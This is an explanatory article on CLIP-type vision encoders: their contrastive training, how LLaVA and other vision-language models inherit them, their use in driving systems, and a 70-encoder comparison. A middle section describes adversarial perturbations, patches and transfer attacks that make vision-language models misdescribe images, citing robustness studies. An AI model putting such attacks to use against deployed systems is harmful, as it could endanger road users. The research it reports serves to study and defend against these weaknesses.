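# CLIP-type vision encoders in large vision-language models and in automated driving

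## What a contrastive vision encoder is and how a language model uses it

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can process. Large vision-language models (LVLMs), which accept images as well as text, usually consist of a vision encoder joined to a language model. Developers rarely train the encoder from scratch, and instead build on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a relative such as OpenCLIP, EVA-CLIP or Google's SigLIP. These encoders are all trained contrastively, meaning that an image network and a text network learn together to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones.

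Some driving systems now contain an LVLM, including its borrowed encoder. The language model has no other access to the image, so it cannot check the image for anything the encoder gets wrong or leaves out. An LVLM failure that arises this way is an inherited weakness. LVLMs also fail in other ways, and telling these failures from inherited weaknesses requires some knowledge of how the parts learn and how they fit together.

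### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, for which they collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but this scaled badly. The network learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Switching to the contrastive task, which asks only which caption belongs to which image, made learning another four times more efficient. They chose the method on efficiency alone, without regard to whether the resulting vectors would hold everything a later user might need, such as distances or the direction in which a car faces.

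In each training batch, the image network produces one vector per image and the text network produces one per caption. The software scales every vector to length one, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. Comparing every image with every caption in a batch of N pairs gives an N×N table of similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N false pairs elsewhere. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had slightly more than a billion entries.

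The loss, the number that training tries to make small, treats each row as a multiple-choice question. For image i, with s_ij as its similarity to caption j, it is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the row into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is small when the true caption gets most of the probability. The temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax separates close scores. CLIP computes the same loss down the columns, matching each caption to its image, and averages the two losses.

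Take three pairs: a bus at the kerb, a stop sign at a junction, a dog on a lawn. Suppose that halfway through training the similarities look like this (the values are invented):

| | "a bus at the kerb" | "a stop sign" | "a dog on a lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus photo | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| stop-sign photo | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| dog photo | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Dividing by τ = 0.1 multiplies every entry by ten before the softmax. The stop-sign row becomes 5, 6, 2, and the true caption gets a probability of e⁶/(e⁵ + e⁶ + e²) = 0.72, which gives a loss of 0.33. The bus photo's true caption gets 0.88, for a loss of 0.13, and the dog photo's gets 0.997, for a loss of 0.003. The loss averages 0.154 over the rows and 0.155 over the columns, so the batch loss is about 0.155. Guessing uniformly among the three captions would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10. The remaining loss comes mostly from the two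 street scenes, so the next weight update mainly moves the bus and stop-sign embeddings apart and has little effect on the dog's.

At a temperature of τ = 1, the stop-sign photo's true caption would get a probability of only 0.39, barely better than chance, while at τ = 0.01 it would get 0.99995 from the same similarities. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues kept it from going below 0.01 because training otherwise became unstable.

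### The sigmoid version

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question for each cell of the table. This is SigLIP. Each pair has a label z, which is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and contributes

$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij} + b)}}$$

Here t is a multiplier that does the work of 1/τ, and b is a learned bias. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. (The paper's printed formula gives b the opposite sign from its pseudocode. Only the pseudocode's version, used above, fits a starting value of −10.)

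On the same table, the bus photo and its own caption start with a score of 10 × 0.6 − 10 = −4, or a 1.8% probability of a match, and the loss for the batch is high, at 3.39 per image. The probability is so low because the starting bias suits real batches, where false pairs outnumber true ones by tens of thousands to one and "no match" is nearly always the right first guess. In a batch of three, the bias would soon rise. At b = −5, the bus photo and its caption reach 73%, and the loss falls to 0.60. The largest single term in the loss then comes from the stop-sign photo paired with the bus caption, which has a match probability of exactly 50%.

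If a fourth caption, "a coach at a bus stop", is added to the batch and also scores 0.6 against the bus photo, the true caption's probability under the softmax loss drops from 0.88 to 0.47, although its own score has not changed. Under the sigmoid loss, the true pair's term stays the same and the new pair adds its own term. Because no cell depends on the rest of its row, the sigmoid loss needs less memory. Zhai and colleagues could fit batches of 4,096 on four chips, compared with 2,048 using the softmax loss. In their experiments, the sigmoid loss gave better results at batch sizes below about 16,000, with little difference above that.

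The two losses are mostly alike in how they could lead to inherited weaknesses. Both treat every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given image. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect; for example, the coach caption may well be true of the bus photo. Both losses also reward the encoder for capturing whatever distinguishes one caption from another. Capturing a detail that captions seldom mention, or that seldom distinguishes two captions, lowers the loss very little, which is a reason to expect the encoder to miss such details.

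### From pixels to an answer

After training, CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a bus" and picking the nearest, but it cannot hold a conversation about the photograph. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2021) turned a standard set of questions about images into this kind of matching task, and CLIP's answers were no better than chance. An LVLM therefore drops CLIP's text network and attaches a language model to the image network. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on such models, describes them as an encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two.

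One example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model widely used in research. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was built from the largest CLIP encoder, in the version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which the encoder turns into a vector and passes through 24 layers. Each layer mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of red metal comes to include information about the bus around it. The output is 576 vectors, called visual tokens.

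The projector, a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, then converts each visual token into a vector of the same size and kind as those the language model uses for words. The converted tokens and the words of the user's question form one sequence. From this sequence, the language model, Vicuna, which has 32 layers in its smaller version, produces the answer one word-piece at a time. It receives the picture only as 576 vectors, without the pixels themselves.

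The contrastive loss, however, directly trained only the one vector that summarises the whole image, which can differ in quality from those 576 vectors. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared three encoders and found that the one trained by SigLIP's method was the best at matching images with class names but the worst as a front end for a language model. A good CLIP-style classification score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same encoder will work with a language model.

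Shrinking an image to fit the encoder can remove detail. When a camera frame is reduced from 1,920 to 336 pixels wide, a factor of 5.7, a road sign that was 80 pixels wide ends up as wide as one patch. Newer models accept larger images, but these produce more tokens. *PaliGemma* (2024), which describes a small Google model with a SigLIP encoder, reports 256 tokens for an image 224 pixels wide and 4,096 for one 896 pixels wide. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's later Gemma 3 also works at 896 pixels but averages the 4,096 patch vectors down to 256. Each token then represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that squeezing large or oblong images into this format can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Its remedy is to cut such images into crops and encode each crop separately.

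### Which parts stay frozen

A frozen part keeps its weights while training changes the others. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout, while the projector and later also the language model were trained to work with its output. For Gemma 3, Google fine-tuned one SigLIP encoder of about 400 million parameters, froze it, and used it in three models whose language parts have 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a more extreme experiment, in which both the encoder and a language model of 743 billion parameters stayed frozen and only a projector of 50 million parameters was trained.

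That paper also states that most current models update the encoder and language model together. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) states that developers often keep the encoder frozen, and that experiments comparing the two choices have given mixed results. The two papers are probably describing different sets of models. Among well-known open families, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from a SigLIP 2 encoder and trains it further along with the rest of the model, according to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders that stay frozen during pre-training. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no separate vision encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) found that this model extracts somewhat less from an image than another Gemma 4 model with an encoder does at a similar token budget, though its results overlap with those of encoder-based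 models in general.

Every model that uses a frozen encoder inherits the encoder's errors unchanged. Further training of the encoder may remove an error, leave it in place or add a new one, and the encoder's name on a model's data sheet then no longer identifies which weights the model uses.

### Perturbations and their size

Much of the evidence on encoders comes from deliberate attacks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. "Small" means that no colour value of any pixel in the altered image z differs from its counterpart in the original image x by more than a limit ε. Images commonly store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 4/255 therefore allows each value to move up or down by at most four steps, or 1.6% of the full range, so a red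 value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124.

The limit applies to each value separately, and the attacker may change all of them at once. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and tiny changes to very many of them, chosen to work together, can change an encoder's output greatly, while random noise of the same size would have little effect. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe changes within 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that an attentive user could notice changes at 4/255.

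The definition assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone at the roadside cannot change every pixel in a passing car's camera image by four steps. Physical attacks instead use an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that is plainly visible but covers only part of the scene. ε is the wrong measure for a patch.

### Three tests of inheritance

When an LVLM gives a wrong answer about an altered image, the fault may lie in the encoder, the projector, the language model, or the way they work together. Three kinds of experiment can help locate it.

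**An image computed using the encoder alone fools the whole model.** The tester uses only the encoder's weights to compute an image that distorts the encoder's output, then gives that image to the complete LVLM. If the LVLM errs on this image but not on random noise of equal size, the encoder's failure was enough to cause the error. The language model may have further weaknesses, which this attack does not test for. The result also doesn't show that contrastive training caused the vulnerability, since image networks trained in other ways are vulnerable to such attacks too. If the LVLM does not err, the result is harder to interpret. The attack may have distorted the summary vector while the language model uses the 576 patch vectors, which could still be vulnerable.

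Replacing only the encoder and checking whether the failure disappears is the closest test to a controlled experiment, provided that everything else stays the same. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with adversarial fine-tuning, which trained the encoder further on perturbed images while keeping its output on normal images close to the original. They could then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining any other part. Under fresh attacks at 4/255, the model's caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, rose from 3.1 with the original encoder to 40.9 with the most robust replacement. The replacement scored 102.4 on unaltered images. It therefore removed much of the failure but not all of it, and the large remainder could come from the new encoder as easily as from the language model.

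If a stable encoder prevents a failure, that does not show that the original encoder was the only cause. The stable encoder may keep a disturbance from reaching a language model that would also have mishandled it.

Swapping in a different kind of encoder gives a less clean comparison, because the existing projector no longer fits. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) tested encoders in LLaVA by retraining the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then training both the projector and the language model on another 665,000 examples. Image sizes were chosen so that every encoder produced the same number of tokens, which removes one distortion. But each encoder ends up with a differently trained language model, so differences in the final score can reflect both the encoder and the language model's training. *LeVLJEPA* controls for this more strictly by freezing the encoder and language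 model and training only the small network between them. It then repeats the comparison with a second language model. The encoders ranked the same both times, which makes the ranking hard to attribute to the language model.

Models that share an encoder can be fooled by the same altered images. An attack is said to transfer when an image computed on one model also works against another. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 contain the same CLIP encoder but have different language models and connecting parts. Schlarmann and colleagues computed altered images on OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA, whose caption score fell from 115.5 on unaltered images to 25.5. Images computed on LLaVA itself lowered the score to 3.1. The shared encoder probably explains the transfer, but the gap between 25.5 and 3.1 suggests that an attack also exploits features of the particular model.

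When adversarial images transfer between two models, the transfer alone is only enough to suspect that a shared encoder is the cause. The models may also share training data, and adversarial images sometimes transfer between networks with no common parts. The comparison therefore needs a control pair of models with different encoders. Without one, a high transfer rate may only mean that the images are hard for all models.

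The reverse inference is more conclusive. If two models have identical encoder weights but fail differently, those weights cannot explain the difference. Gemma 3 allows such comparisons because three of its language models use the same frozen encoder. *On the Limits of Scale*, which studies cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one, includes 26 comparisons within the Gemma 3 family, and the encoder's weights cannot explain why the larger model does worse in them.

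### What an LVLM may do in a vehicle

How much an inherited weakness matters on the road depends on what the LVLM is used for. The risk is lowest when the LVLM only describes the scene to a passenger, a remote operator or an engineer sorting recordings, while another system drives. A wrong description then does harm only if somebody acts on it.

An LVLM's output can also serve as advice to a planner, the software that computes the vehicle's path. For example, the output might describe a worker waving traffic into the other lane and recommend slowing down. The planner normally has data on nearby objects from other sensors and can factor in the advice or reject it, so the result depends heavily on how well it evaluates the advice. If the encoder misses the worker, the planner receives no advice about the worker to evaluate.

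Encoder errors affect the car most directly when the model produces the driving path itself. Such a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the positions the vehicle should pass through over the next few seconds, so an encoder error can change how the car moves unless a separate safety system intervenes. That movement changes what the camera records next, and errors may then shrink or build up. Only a closed-loop test, in which the model's decisions alter its later input, can show which happens. An open-loop test compares the proposed path with a fixed recording.

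CLIP was not designed for any of these uses. Radford and colleagues listed recognizing German traffic signs and estimating the distance to the nearest car among the tasks on which CLIP did poorly when given only class descriptions. But those results concern matching images with phrases. A model trained further on driving data may recover information that the matching missed from the patch vectors, as long as the encoder preserved it.

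## LLaVA and how a frozen CLIP encoder became the usual choice

Before CLIP, most systems that combined images with language relied on an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things in a photograph and names them. The most widely used detector, Bottom-Up Top-Down (BUTD), was trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn and hand-labelled boxes, and produced one vector per box. Other systems divided the image into a grid and used a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Both approaches needed expensive hand labels and learned only the labelled categories. A detector without a category for traffic cones, for example, would either miss a cone or label it as something else.

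### The study that replaced the detector

Shen and colleagues had found that CLIP did no better than chance when it answered questions only by matching images with text. They also tried replacing the image encoders in existing systems with CLIP's. These systems answered questions about photographs, wrote captions, and guided a simulated agent through a building by following written directions.

| Task and measure | ImageNet encoder | Object detector | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, largest tested |
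|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, % correct | 67.2 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Captions, agreement with human captions | 118.8 | 127.7 | 127.9 | 134.2 |
| Navigation, % of routes completed | 53.5 | – | 56.2 | 59.2 |

ResNet-50 is a common image network with 50 layers. In the first two rows the ImageNet encoder has that design too, so the gains of 4.3 and 9.1 points come from how the network learned and not from its size. They do not show which part of the learning mattered, since CLIP had both a different task and far more images. Against the detectors, CLIP's ResNet-50 roughly broke even, and only the larger network pulled clearly ahead. (The detector in the first row was itself built on a bigger network.)

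Shen and colleagues then trained a complete system on 9.18 million image-text pairs before fine-tuning it on each task. With the largest CLIP encoder, it answered 76.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for VinVL, which used a detector trained on four labelled datasets. On GQA, another set of questions, VinVL scored higher, with 65.1% to 61.4%. Shen and colleagues suspected that GQA favours detectors because its makers generated the questions from labelled boxes.

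The study made a good case for using CLIP but not for freezing it, because the encoder kept training with the rest of the system in those larger experiments. The extra training raised the ResNet-50 version's score on the questions from 64.7% to 73.9%, and a detector-based system's from 66.7% to 72.4%. Shen and colleagues credited CLIP's larger gain to unfreezing, but they compared an unfrozen CLIP with a frozen detector, so some of the gain may come from CLIP itself.

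CLIP also came as a patch-based vision transformer (ViT). Shen and colleagues tested one version, ViT-B, which did badly whenever a system used its patch vectors. It answered 56.2% of the questions correctly and scored 58.0 on captions, less than half the ResNet's caption score. When they trained a detector on the patch vectors, its average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, was 0.03, compared with 3.14 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. They suspected that the patch vectors held too little information about where things are. On navigation, where the agent used only the single summary vector, ViT-B did about as well as the ResNet. ViT-L/14, which later became the default encoder, is a larger relative of ViT-B, and LVLMs use its patch vectors.

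### Flamingo and BLIP-2

The systems in the 2021 study needed separate fine-tuning for every task. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind set out to build one model, *Flamingo*, that could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt. They froze an existing language model, Chinchilla, to keep its abilities.

DeepMind trained its own vision encoder instead of using OpenAI's, and froze it as well. The encoder is a convolutional network called NFNet-F6 with 435 million parameters, trained with CLIP's loss on very large collections of captioned images, including ALIGN, which holds 1.8 billion pairs. A module called the Perceiver Resampler condenses the encoder's output to 64 vectors, whatever the size of the image. New layers between the language model's existing layers use cross-attention to add information from those vectors to the text, weighting each vector by its relevance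 to each word-piece.

Each new layer has a gate that multiplies its output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the image has no influence at first and the model behaves exactly like Chinchilla. If training moves α to 0.5, 46% of the layer's output gets through. Freezing the language model turned out to matter a good deal. In a version of Flamingo with 3.2 billion parameters, the overall score was 70.7 with the language model frozen and 62.7 when training also updated it. (The score averages five benchmarks, each as a percentage of the best earlier result.)

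In the same version, Alayrac and colleagues replaced their encoder with OpenAI's public CLIP ViT-L/14, and the score fell from 70.7 to 64.9. The CLIP encoder received smaller images, 224 pixels wide instead of 320, which may explain part of the drop. Still, DeepMind had evidence a year before LLaVA that a contrastive encoder could be better than CLIP's.

*BLIP-2* (2023) introduced a connection that takes less compute to train, the Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors that collect information from the encoder's output. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) summarises its two training stages. In the first, the Q-Former is trained to match images with captions, classify whether a caption fits an image, and generate captions. In the second, a linear layer passes its output to a frozen language model, and the only training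 task is captioning. BLIP-2 is available with either CLIP's ViT-L/14 or the larger ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP as its encoder. Its developers kept the encoder frozen in both stages but unfroze it to fine-tune the model for answering questions about images.

### LLaVA step by step

LLaVA had the simplest connection of the three. Liu and colleagues took OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the language model Vicuna, and a single matrix W between them. If Z holds the encoder's patch vectors, the language model receives

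$$H = W Z$$

CLIP's patch vectors have 1,024 numbers each and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna works with vectors of 5,120, so W contains about 5.2 million trainable numbers. Liu and colleagues said they chose such a lightweight connection because it let them repeat experiments on the training data quickly. They left testing the connection designs of Flamingo and BLIP-2 for future work.

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in the data. Plenty of captioned images existed, but there were few examples of a person asking about a picture and getting a useful answer. They had a text-only version of GPT-4 write such examples. In place of each photograph, they gave it the photograph's captions and a list of the objects in it with the coordinates of their boxes, all taken from COCO, a labelled collection of everyday scenes. From five captions and some coordinates for a photograph of people loading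 an SUV in an underground car park, GPT-4 wrote a conversation about the vehicle, a detailed description, and an answer to the question of what challenges the people face (fitting all the luggage in). The full set has 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning.

GPT-4 was given only the captions and boxes, not the photographs, so its answers could not reliably include anything else. If neither mentioned that the SUV's brake lights were on, the data did not train LLaVA to report it. Because CLIP also learned from captions, it is harder to tell which of LLaVA's weaknesses come from the encoder. When LLaVA misses a detail that people seldom write down, the encoder may have lost it, or the language model may never have learned to use it.

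Training took place in two stages with the same objective, which was to raise the probability of the correct answer,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image, question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where x₁ to x_L are the word-pieces of the answer. What changes between the stages is the data and the set of weights that may move.

In stage 1, Liu and colleagues trained only the projector, W, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. They selected 595,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a web collection. The selection limited very common phrases and did not seek out phrases that occurred fewer than three times. They turned each pair into an exchange in which the user asks for a brief description and the caption is the answer. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128, or roughly 4,650 updates, and took under four hours on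 eight Nvidia A100 processors.

**Stage 2: the projector and the language model.** Three passes through the 158,000 written examples followed, in batches of 32, or about 14,800 updates. This took under ten hours on the same machines. W and all of Vicuna's weights could now change, while CLIP stayed frozen. (Vo's textbook has most of the language model frozen in this stage as well, which does not match the original paper.)

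All of LLaVA's training took at most 112 processor-hours. Training the largest Flamingo model took 15 days on 1,536 of Google's chips, or about 553,000 chip-hours. The chips differ, and the models differ greatly in size and purpose, but only LLaVA's training was within a university group's budget.

Liu and colleagues wrote 60 questions about 24 varied images. GPT-4 answered them from detailed written descriptions of the images, then rated each model's answers against its own. LLaVA scored 67.3% of GPT-4's rating, BLIP-2 38.1% and OpenFlamingo, an open rebuild of Flamingo, 19.1%. LLaVA probably had some advantage with GPT-4 as the judge, because it learned its style from GPT-4. The encoder cannot explain much of LLaVA's lead, since the other two models also have CLIP-type encoders. A test on a second set of images shows more clearly that the gain came from the second training stage. With the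 same frozen encoder, LLaVA scored 21.5 without that stage and 85.1 with it.

One of LLaVA's failures involved a photograph of a refrigerator containing strawberries and yoghurt. When asked whether the refrigerator held strawberry-flavoured yoghurt, LLaVA said yes. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognising the parts but not how they relate. They also warned that LLaVA inherits problems from CLIP and Vicuna, including bias. They did not test which of the two caused the yoghurt error. They could have done so by swapping the encoder, as Schlarmann and colleagues later did for adversarial images.

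### Why this encoder

Researchers most often explain the choice of CLIP by saying that its vectors are already aligned with language, so a small projector is enough to translate them. LLaVA's success with a single matrix fits this account. But CLIP's training directly aligned only the summary vector, whereas LLaVA feeds the patch vectors to Vicuna, which had no part in that training. Liu and colleagues even got slightly better results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, with vectors from the layer before CLIP's last (90.9% correct, against 90.0%). They suggested that the last layer concentrates on the image as a whole and the one before it keeps more local detail. Skipping stage 1 lowered the score to 85.8%, so the projector still needed training to translate CLIP's vectors. LLaVA doesn't show how much CLIP's training on captions made this easier, because Liu and colleagues did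 not try an encoder trained without language. Later rankings of many encoders provide better evidence on this question.

The case for broad web data is stronger. Shen and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison supports it, although the training task changed along with the data. So does the incidental finding that LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photograph even though he appears nowhere in its own training images. Liu and colleagues inferred that he may have appeared in CLIP's training data. A detector trained on a fixed list of object types would not have learned to recognize him. More data is not enough by itself, though. In the Flamingo experiments, a smaller DeepMind network scored 62.7, below CLIP's 64.9.

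The field probably settled on OpenAI's encoder because CLIP's weights were public. DeepMind had a better encoder by its own measurements but had not released it, so OpenFlamingo, which copied DeepMind's design, used CLIP. Nobody has tested this explanation experimentally, but neither argument above explains the choice of a weaker encoder, and it is hard to find another reason.

Saving computation explains why the encoder was frozen more than why it was CLIP, since freezing any other encoder would bring the same savings. With a frozen encoder, training does not have to compute and store corrections to the encoder's weights, and Alayrac and colleagues noted that this let them use larger images with moderate extra computation. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that for simple chat it was enough to train LLaVA's projection layer, with the language model frozen too, although this took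 longer. For quality, Shen and colleagues had recommended unfreezing the encoder where the computing budget allowed it, so the habit of freezing began as a way to save computation, not because frozen encoders had been found to perform better.

After LLaVA, CLIP spread mainly through imitation, as later papers show directly. *SVIT* (2023) and *StableLLaVA* (2023), both from the summer after LLaVA's release, describe new training data but otherwise keep LLaVA's design. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 to compare two images and again kept CLIP ViT-L/14. That same year, *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) described an LVLM's encoder as usually some fixed variant of CLIP, most commonly ViT-L/14. *ViCA* (February 2026) changed how the language model processes visual tokens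 but still kept nearly everything else from LLaVA-1.5, including the encoder, projector, data and training settings.

Copying LLaVA so closely made sense, because changing one part at a time keeps a comparison clean. However, everyone kept the encoder, so years of work on LLaVA's descendants show that CLIP was popular but provide little evidence about whether it was the best choice.

### From chat to driving

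*LLaRA* (2024) applied the LLaVA recipe to robot control with little change. It started from a trained LLaVA model and fine-tuned the projector and language model on robot instructions, while keeping the vision encoder frozen. The robot's only visual information therefore came from an encoder chosen for describing photographs.

Driving systems built on LVLMs also typically use a pre-trained encoder like CLIP's, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025). A later study by the same group, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026), cites surveys that count more than 20 designs for driving with an LVLM. The two studies describe three of these designs in enough detail to trace their parts.

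| Driving model | Vision encoder | Origin of the encoder | Connection to the language model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | CLIP ViT-L/14, for images of 336 pixels | OpenAI | Cross-attention, as in Flamingo | MPT-7B |
| OmniDrive (version Omni-L) | EVA-02-L | EVA family, which includes CLIP-type encoders | Small projector, as in LLaVA | LLaMA2-7B |
| LeapVAD | The encoder inside Qwen-VL-7B | Alibaba's Qwen-VL, a complete LVLM | Qwen-VL describes the scene and picks out critical objects for a separate decision module | Qwen1.5-1.8B and GPT-4 |

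Driving models use connector designs from general vision-language models as well as their encoders. OmniDrive, for example, has a second version, Omni-Q, that uses a Q-Former as BLIP-2 does. In Dolphins, the encoder that processes all the visual input is also a small part of the model. Even with its text network, CLIP ViT-L/14 has 428 million parameters, less than 6% of Dolphins' 7.5 billion.

Only the Dolphins entry names a specific set of public weights. For OmniDrive, Fernandez and colleagues list EVA-02-L in their table and call it an EVA-CLIP encoder in their text. The EVA-02 family also includes encoders trained without a contrastive objective, so the name does not show how OmniDrive's encoder was trained. For LeapVAD, they list the encoder as Qwen-VL-7B, which is a complete model with its own encoder, and elsewhere they group LeapVAD with the CLIP-based systems. To attribute a failure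 of LeapVAD to CLIP, one would first need to know which encoder weights it contains and whether Alibaba's training changed them.

These three systems also don't show how common CLIP is across all driving designs. Fernandez and colleagues selected them because they use only cameras, connect vision and language in different ways, and have public code. These criteria excluded DriveGPT4, VLP and DriVLMe, which have no public implementation, and LMDrive, which adds LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Developers who publish their code may well be more likely to use public encoders, and if so, the sample overstates CLIP's share. LMDrive's use of LiDAR also matters for safety, because the LiDAR data may still contain an obstacle that the camera encoder misses.

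## Seventy encoders compared, and whether CLIP-type training still leads

Nearly all of LLaVA's descendants kept CLIP, so testing whether another encoder would do better requires a study that changes only the encoder. *Cambrian-1* (2024) made such a comparison, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite it in *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) as evidence that CLIP-type encoders clearly outperform DINO, a family of encoders trained on images without captions. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training all 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three small language models.

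### One recipe for 210 models

Yang and colleagues count versions of the same network with different image sizes or training sets as separate encoders, so the 70 encoders represent far fewer designs. Forty-three learned from images with captions: OpenAI's CLIP, 15 versions of SigLIP 2, 24 versions of Meta's MetaCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, and three of the Perception Encoder. Another 11, mostly DINO and its successors, learned from images alone. The remaining 16 include networks trained to reconstruct images and small networks trained to imitate larger ones.

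Training followed LLaVA's two stages, used the LLaVA-1.5 data and kept the encoder frozen throughout. The language models were Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Qwen3 (1.7 billion) and SmolLM2 (1.7 billion).

Yang and colleagues then tested every model on the same examples, up to 1,000 from each of 11 benchmarks. MMMU, MMBench and ScienceQA contain exam-style and general questions, while VQAv2 and GQA contain questions about photographs. TextVQA, DocVQA and ChartQA require the model to read text in photographs, documents and charts. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a named object is present, and COCO and Flickr30K test captioning. A model's final score is the plain average of its 11 benchmark scores.

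Of the 210 models ranked by that average, the top 46 all use encoders trained with captions. The best encoder for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 was a version of SigLIP 2, and the best for SmolLM2 was a version of MetaCLIP 2, which is also CLIP-type. On this evidence CLIP-type training still leads, though the best result for OpenAI's own CLIP ranks 25th.

These are some of the results with Qwen2.5:

| Encoder | Image width in pixels | TextVQA | GQA | Average of 11 |
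|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 512 | 47.8 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 224 | 37.6 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2 Large | 256 | 38.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP Large | 224 | 32.6 | 51.3 | 49.8 |
| Pixio Large (reconstructs images) | – | 11.2 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| DINOv2 Giant (images alone) | – | 10.7 | 50.6 | 44.4 |

Pixio was the strongest encoder trained without captions. It beat CLIP on GQA and roughly matched it on POPE and COCO captions, but scored 21 points lower on TextVQA, which accounts for half of the difference between their averages. For a model that needs to locate objects but never read text, there is little reason in these results to prefer CLIP.

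The language model mattered more than the choice between CLIP and SigLIP 2. With the same frozen CLIP encoder, the average was 49.8 with Qwen2.5, 47.8 with Qwen3 and 40.5 with SmolLM2.

### CLIP and SigLIP 2 at the same image size

Google presented SigLIP 2 in 2025 as a multilingual successor to SigLIP with better localisation and more informative patch vectors. At 224 pixels, CLIP and SigLIP 2's So400m both divide the image into 256 patches, so they give the language model the same number of tokens. So400m scored higher than CLIP by 3.3 points with Qwen2.5, 1.3 with Qwen3 and 2.3 with SmolLM2.

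With Qwen2.5, half of So400m's lead over CLIP came from the two captioning benchmarks. This part of the lead depended on the language model, and with Qwen3, CLIP scored 2.7 points higher than So400m on COCO captions. So400m's advantage in reading text was more consistent, at 5.0, 3.8 and 10.4 points on TextVQA with the three language models.

So400m is also larger than CLIP's network. SigLIP 2 Large is closer to CLIP in size, and at 256 pixels it too produces 256 patches. Its lead over CLIP was only 1.0 point with Qwen2.5, 1.3 with Qwen3 and 1.8 with SmolLM2.

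Comparing each encoder's best score gives a wider gap, 55.0 to 49.8, but image size could account for most of it. Yang and colleagues tested one So400m design at three sizes with Qwen2.5, and its average rose from 51.4 at 256 pixels to 53.1 at 384 and 55.0 at 512. Its TextVQA score rose by ten points. They tested CLIP only at 224 pixels, leaving out the 336-pixel version that LLaVA-1.5 uses, so the study doesn't show how much CLIP would have narrowed the gap at a larger image size.

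Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs, which is a serious limitation when the differences are this small. SigLIP 2 Large at 512 pixels averaged 54.5 with Qwen2.5 but 39.2 with Qwen3, although the 384-pixel version reached 52.6 with Qwen3. The training run may have gone wrong, or the encoder and language model may fit badly together, and there is no way to tell without a second run. A lead of one to three points looks small next to that 15-point difference. The lead does appear with all three language models, but if there were no real difference, that would still happen by chance one time in eight.

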